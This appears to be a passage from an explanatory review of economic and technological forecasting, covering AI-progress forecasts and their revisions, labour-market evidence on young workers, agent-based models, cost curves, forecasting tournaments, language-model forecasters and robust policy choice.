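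Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found the same pattern in newer forecasts. Many of these came from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys experts and superforecasters. Todd, a panel member who was more optimistic about AI than most, forecast in August 2025 that AI would score 32% on a set of very hard mathematics problems by the end of 2026. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to first solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that AI had solved one.

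Todd chose which forecasts to review after seeing the results, and had already argued that AI might match human abilities by 2030, so the review is weaker evidence than the tournament. The review includes some forecasts that were too optimistic, mostly by the heads of AI companies. Another comes from *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario and estimated that the quantities they had predicted were moving at about 65% of the forecast pace. They later raised that estimate to 75%.

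The same group then brought its forecasts forward. In the spring, Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little change in August. But in November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. Even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had previously given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

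Their main reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as in the past, and that perhaps 80% of the speedup came from AI helping with the research. Under the AI Futures Project's model, the chance of AI helping that much by November had been less than 4%. Forecasters should change their minds after a surprise that large. However, Anthropic made METR remove most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate.

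All three revisions in 2026 brought the dates closer. Under Nordhaus's test, such a run could be a sign that the forecasters are adjusting slowly, but three revisions by one group are far too few to show it. Other forecasters also shortened their timelines after METR's report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists several, including the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz adds that many sceptics remain.

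### Growth, productivity and jobs so far

Todd noted in October 2026 that faster progress in AI had not yet had a large effect on US GDP or employment. Most forecasters had correctly expected no large effect by then. It will take time to tell from productivity figures which scenario is unfolding. Labour productivity was growing by 1.9% a year in 2025, and the economists in the survey forecast 2.0% for 2030 both in the slow scenario and overall. Only the moderate and rapid scenarios, at 2.5% and 3.2%, would look clearly different from the 2025 rate.

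GDP growth is a less direct sign of AI's effects. It averaged 2.4% a year from 2021 to 2025, close to the economists' overall forecast for 2030. But building a data centre adds to GDP straight away, whether or not the AI in it makes anyone more productive.

The economists forecast unemployment of 5.0% in 2030, or 6.0% if AI progresses rapidly. The share of adults working or looking for work fell from 62.6% in January 2025 to about 62% in February 2026. That is more than a third of the decline the economists expected by 2030, though ageing alone could explain a fall of that size.

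AI companies' sales have grown much faster than forecast. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined sales of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July, according to Todd. That is a lot for two companies but well under 1% of US GDP.

### The dispute over young workers

If AI is reducing employment, the effect may show first among young workers, because firms can stop hiring beginners without dismissing anyone. In 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to other workers. Brynjolfsson and the payroll company ADP now also track 4.6 million workers. In July 2026 their figures showed employment in this group shrinking by more than 4% a year, according to Lichtenberg, while the labour market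 as a whole looked calm.

Karger and colleagues review studies of American workers of all ages, which found less change. Martha Gimbel and colleagues reported in 2025 that the shares of workers in occupations more and less exposed to AI had stayed broadly stable. In February 2026 Scott Davis of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas found that employment in highly exposed sectors had lagged behind the rest of the economy since late 2022, but wages there had not fallen.

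These results can all be true, since the studies cover different groups of workers and measure different things. For example, a firm that hires fewer graduates and keeps its older staff longer can have fewer young workers but the same headcount. It is harder to tell whether AI caused the decline, because ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, when interest rates were rising and technology companies were cutting back after a hiring boom. Comparing jobs that are exposed to AI with jobs that aren't may pick up the effects of those changes too.

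A Danish study by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard tests this more directly. If AI is replacing young workers, employment should fall most at firms that use it. They found that employment fell similarly among young Danes in exposed jobs, but the decline was not linked to whether their employers had adopted AI. This counts against the simplest explanation, that firms adopted AI and stopped hiring. It does not rule out that some firms stopped hiring because they expected to need fewer people later.

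In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the largest technology companies would keep hiring about as few beginners as they do now.

### Which forecasts can be scored?

| Forecast | When it can be scored | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' predictions for METR's first coding trial | Already | Wrong direction: 38–39% less time forecast, 19% more measured |
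| Expert panel: share of work that AI would assist by the end of 2025 | Already | Too low: most expected 4%, and it was 5.7% |
| *AI 2027*: quantities predicted for 2025 | Already | Too fast |
| Superforecasters: AI revenue at the end of 2026 | Nearly | Too low: revenue passed the forecast in July |
| Economists: chance that the US adopts each of six policies by the end of 2026, from under 1% for a basic income to 15% for a huge federal AI programme | January 2027 | Open |
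| Lifland and colleagues: AI that can replace the best AI researchers in 2027 | End of 2027, if nobody deliberately slows AI down | Open |
| Economists: 2.5% growth, and the probability of each scenario | 2030 | Open |
| Economists: effects of rapid progress | 2030 and 2050, if rapid progress happens | Open |
| "We Must Act Now" | Never | No number or probability to check |

Most of the forecasts in the table that can already be scored are about AI's abilities, sales and use. Forecasts of growth and employment across the whole economy will take years longer to score. The most important of these, about what happens if AI progresses rapidly, may never be tested, because the economists who made them give rapid progress only a 14% chance.

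## Do other forecasting methods cope better with structural change?

Some proposed alternatives to standard economic models already have forecasting records. The fair test is out of sample, where a method forecasts a period using only earlier data. The choice of period also matters, because ten calm years provide little evidence of how a method handles a lasting change. Statistical corrections help only after a change has caused errors, and models with bounded parameters may give a range too wide to use, so a method that coped better would be valuable.

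### Simulating every household and firm

An agent-based model simulates many separate households and firms that follow rules, without assuming that supply matches demand. In *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model* (2023), Poledna, Miess and colleagues built a model of Austria with an agent for each of its 8.8 million people and more than half a million businesses.

A furniture maker in the model starts each quarter by forecasting growth and inflation. Like all the agents, it uses a simple rule that predicts each figure from its latest value, and it re-estimates the rule as new data arrive. The computer then adds random shocks, for example to exports. Next, firms look for loans and workers, and some fail to find enough. After production, customers arrive in random order and pick sellers partly by chance, favouring large firms and low prices. If too few pick the furniture maker, it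 is left with unsold tables and cuts production, and the workers it lays off have less to spend elsewhere. Finally, the computer updates everyone's accounts, and firms that owe more than they own go bankrupt. Poledna and colleagues ran this simulation 500 times, each covering twelve quarters, and averaged the results.

They made forecasts from 39 starting points between 2010 and 2019 and concluded that the model "can compete" with a DSGE model and standard statistical models. As far as they knew, no earlier agent-based model had done so. The standard is modest, though; *Macroeconomic Forecasting from Input-Output Tables Alone* (2026) notes that DSGE forecasts more than one quarter ahead are no more accurate than simple benchmarks.

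Later tests gave mixed results. In *BeforeIT.jl*, Meligrana, Devetak and colleagues (2025) ran a variant of the model for many EU countries over the same decade and compared it with a rule that predicts each variable from its own past. In forecasts four quarters ahead, the model did better on investment in several countries, but the simple rule tended to do better on GDP and inflation. *Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model* (2024) extends the model in another way and tests it on 38 countries. For Austria from 2015 to 2018, this extended model predicted consumption well, but neither it nor the methods it was compared with predicted investment well.

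None of these periods included a shock as large as the 2008 crisis or the pandemic. A later version for the euro area does produce the start of the Great Recession without an outside shock. That would be the most relevant success if its builders had not designed it long after 2008, when they knew what had gone wrong.

Critics have long objected that agent-based models have too many free parameters. Once economists stop assuming that people are fully rational, they can choose among countless rules of behaviour. Ten yes-or-no choices give 1,024 possible models, some of which will fit past data by luck. Poledna and colleagues respond by taking most of their parameters directly from official statistics and by testing out of sample. This answers the objection better for parameter values than for behavioural rules, because official statistics don't record how households decide where to shop.

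Agents in the Austrian model update their expectations, which partly meets Lucas's criticism of older models. But each industry combines labour, equipment and materials in fixed proportions, the list of 62 industries never changes, and separately estimated equations determine exports, imports and public spending. If AI let law firms do the same work with half the staff, the modeller would have to enter that change manually.

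### Where displaced workers can go

*Automation and occupational mobility* (del Rio-Chanona, Mealy and colleagues, 2019) presents a narrower agent-based model that follows workers as they change occupation. The model uses a network of 464 occupations, linked using records of Americans' job changes from 2010 to 2017.

In each step of the simulation, some workers lose their jobs, employers open vacancies, and each unemployed worker applies for one. Workers are more likely to apply to an occupation if it has many vacancies and if people from their old occupation often move there. Suppose the network gives former clerks a weight of 0.6 for clerical work, 0.3 for sales and 0.1 for care work, and these occupations have 10, 20 and 40 vacancies. Multiplying each weight by the number of vacancies gives 6, 6 and 4, so 37.5% of the clerks apply for clerical jobs, 37.5% for sales and 25% for care work.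 Each employer then hires one applicant at random, and vacancies without applicants stay open.

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues simulated a gradual shift in demand for labour away from the occupations that Frey and Osborne had rated as automatable. Unemployment rose from 5.3% to a peak of 6.7%. When they let workers move equally easily into any occupation, it rose only from 4.1% to 4.7%. Occupations with the same exposure could also fare differently. Frey and Osborne gave dispatchers and pharmacy aides the same score of 0.72, but long-term unemployment rose by 19% among dispatchers and fell by about as much among pharmacy aides.

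Exposure scores alone cannot show such differences, but the simulation is a scenario, not a forecast. In the main version, total demand for labour stays constant, so every job that disappears from one occupation reappears in another. The occupations and the links between them never change, and the model leaves out wages. It reproduces how US unemployment and vacancies moved together after 2008, but del Rio-Chanona and colleagues chose its parameters to match those years.

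### Cost curves

In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labour needed to build an aircraft fell by about 20% each time total production doubled. Many other products have since followed a similar pattern, known as Wright's law:

cost = cost of the first unit × (total units made)^(−b)

A 20% fall per doubling corresponds to a *b* of 0.32. After ten doublings, the cost is 0.8^10, or about 11% of what it was. But ten doublings multiply total production by 1,024, which might take a new technology twenty years and might never happen for an old one. Wright's law therefore predicts the cost at a given level of total production, and predicting when the cost will fall that far also requires a forecast of production.

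In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested several formulas on 62 technologies, using only the data available before each forecast. Wright's law did best, slightly ahead of a rule that costs fall by a constant percentage each year.

Solar power is the best-known case in which extending a simple trend would have been more accurate than expert forecasts. In *Empirically Grounded Technology Forecasts and the Energy Transition*, Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average was 2.6% a year, and none was above 6%. The actual rate was 15%. Over ten years, the average projection implies a fall of 23%, while the actual rate implies a fall of 80%. The International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy, also repeatedly projected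 in its main scenarios that yearly solar installations would level off, but they kept growing. Those scenarios assumed only policies that governments had adopted or announced, so part of the error came from that assumption.

Solar power is a famous example because its forecasts were so wrong, which makes a comparison across several technologies fairer. *Comparing Expert Elicitation and Model-Based Probabilistic Technology Cost Forecasts for the Energy Transition* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) tested experts' forecasts and forecasts based on cost trends against the 2019 costs of six energy technologies. The trend-based forecasts were closer, and their stated ranges contained the actual cost much more often. But both methods underestimated progress in almost every technology, probably because new policies and markets had changed the energy sector.

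A cost curve assumes a constant rate of learning. Solar panels stopped getting cheaper for several years in the mid-2000s, when silicon was scarce, and US nuclear power stations became more expensive as companies built more of them.

Even a perfect forecast of a technology's cost would leave most of its economic effects unpredicted. If panels make up a third of the cost of a solar power system, making them 90% cheaper makes the whole system only 30% cheaper, and its owner may still need batteries and a connection to the grid. Computing costs fell rapidly throughout the years when Solow saw no effect of computers in the productivity statistics. The effect on jobs also depends on how much more people buy when the price falls.

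### Forecasting tournaments

Another approach is to improve the forecasters. In 2011 IARPA, which funds research for US intelligence agencies, began a four-year forecasting tournament with questions such as whether a country would leave the euro. Philip Tetlock, whose earlier research had found that experts barely beat chance, and Barbara Mellers led one of the competing groups, the Good Judgment Project. They recruited thousands of volunteers and randomly assigned them to work alone or in teams, with or without training, to measure whether teamwork and training helped.

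Tetlock and Gardner report in *Superforecasting* (2015) that about an hour of training improved accuracy by roughly 10%, and that teams were 23% more accurate than people working alone. Each year the project grouped its best 2% of forecasters, whom it called superforecasters, into teams. It combined everyone's forecasts by giving more weight to people with good records. It then moved the average away from 50%, because people who each hold different evidence would usually be more confident if they shared it. Squaring the odds, for example, turns an average of 70% into 84%. The combined forecasts beat the tournament's control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second.

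Most of the questions closed within a year, and there is much less evidence about longer forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 2022 tournament in which participants underestimated progress in AI. On the 38 questions resolved by mid-2025, superforecasters and subject specialists were about equally accurate overall. For forecasts ten or more years ahead, there is hardly any evidence beyond Tetlock's small study of nuclear weapons and borders.

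Tournaments also produce forecasts only for changes that somebody has thought to ask about, such as a country leaving the euro, so they can miss new kinds of change.

### AI forecasters

In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave language models the plans researchers had registered before running studies, mostly randomised experiments, and asked the models to predict the results. The main sample contains 1,459 results from 36 papers that first appeared in 2026. The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, forecast the 862 results released after its training data ended. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, or about half a point on an exam where marks have a standard deviation of 10, compared with 0.082 for predicting the average effect from the other papers. Astra's average squared error was 39% lower than that benchmark's and 47% lower than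 the error from always predicting no effect.

The models' uncertainty ranges were also realistic. They should have contained 80% of the results, and for five of the six models they contained between 75% and 83%.

The results are impressive, but the benchmarks were simple rules, so they do not show that the models beat human specialists. The sample is also selective, since only about a tenth of the 14,103 questions drawn from the research plans entered the main analysis, mostly because the rest could not be matched to a comparable published result. Vivalt adds that well-documented studies may be the easiest to predict. Experiments also compare groups of people living in the same economy at the same time. A structural change would affect both groups, so predicting the difference between them is poor evidence that a model could foresee the change.

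A more basic problem with tests on past economic data is that the model's training data may include the outcomes. A model trained on text from 2023 may have learned the 2022 inflation rate. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) found in *The Memorization Problem* that language models could recall many past economic figures exactly, and that instructing them to ignore later information did not reliably prevent this. Vivalt therefore used only results released after each model's training data ended, gave the models no web access, and excluded papers whose findings had appeared earlier in talks or the press. Each model's forecasts beat the benchmark even without the half of the papers it predicted best.

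Iadisernia and Camassa (2025), in *Prompting for Policy*, tested GPT-4o, a 2024 model, against the professional forecasters in the ECB's quarterly survey. They gave it the data available at the time of each survey from 2013 to 2025 and had it answer as 2,368 invented experts. Its median forecasts were about as accurate as the professionals'. But only six of the 50 surveys came after its training data ended. On those six, its average error was larger than the professionals' for current-year inflation (0.10 points against 0.01) and smaller for current-year unemployment (0.05 against 0.15).

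The invented experts also agreed almost completely. The standard deviation of their forecasts for next year's GDP growth was typically 0.05 points, compared with 0.26 for the humans. Asking one model 2,368 times is therefore much more like consulting one forecaster than a panel, and a central bank that treated the agreement as certainty would be badly overconfident.

AI has improved quickly at forecasting general questions about world events. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) found that the models then available were clearly worse than expert forecasters on questions from 2024, and that eleven of the twelve models scored worse on economics than on politics. By July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable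 from superforecasters on its test. In *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, the institute had earlier extrapolated that parity would come in November.

The institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to adjust for how hard their questions were compared with newer ones. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that those superforecasters worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but its objection fits the tournament evidence that teams do better. On Metaculus, a forecasting website, professional forecasters still outperformed individual AI systems in 2026, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*.

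Some of the accuracy of AI systems may also come from market prices. Good Judgment describes a Financial Times test in which an AI system relied heavily on market prices and predicted US interest rate decisions about as well as the market did. This approach works well except when the market is wrong, as it was about oil prices in 2022.

### Choosing policies for many futures

Governments sometimes have to act without a forecast they trust. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), of the US research institute RAND, set out a method for doing so in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*. Analysts simulate each policy in many possible futures, often thousands, and look for the conditions in which it fails badly. They then revise the policies and choose one that does acceptably well across most of the futures.

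Suppose a government is choosing between a large retraining programme now and a small one that expands automatically if unemployment rises in occupations exposed to AI. The table gives invented net benefits in billions of pounds.

| Policy | Slow AI progress | Moderate progress | Rapid progress | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large programme now | −6 | 4 | 10 | 5 |
| Small programme that can expand | −1 | 3 | 7 | 3 |

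Regret is how much worse a policy does than the best available policy in the same future. The large programme does better in two of the three futures, but if progress is slow, it does 5 billion worse than the small one. The small programme is never more than 3 billion behind, so a government that wants to limit its regret would choose it, while a government confident of rapid progress would choose the large programme.

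London's flood defence plan works similarly. Officials monitor sea level and other signs of change and have set dates for deciding whether to build larger barriers, so they did not have to settle on one forecast for the whole century.

Analysts using this method don't have to agree on probabilities, but the recommendation still depends on which futures they include. For example, in a fourth future, unemployment might rise too fast for the small programme to expand in time. If its benefits were then 12 billion lower than the large programme's, the recommendation would reverse. Analysts also have to estimate the benefits in each future, usually with a model whose parameters are also fixed.

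Scenarios are hard to score because they don't include probabilities. Before the 1973 crisis, the oil company Shell considered a scenario in which oil prices rose sharply, but people remember it because it came true. A judge could check whether the outcome fell within the range of a set of scenarios, but scenario writers can always pass that test by widening the range.
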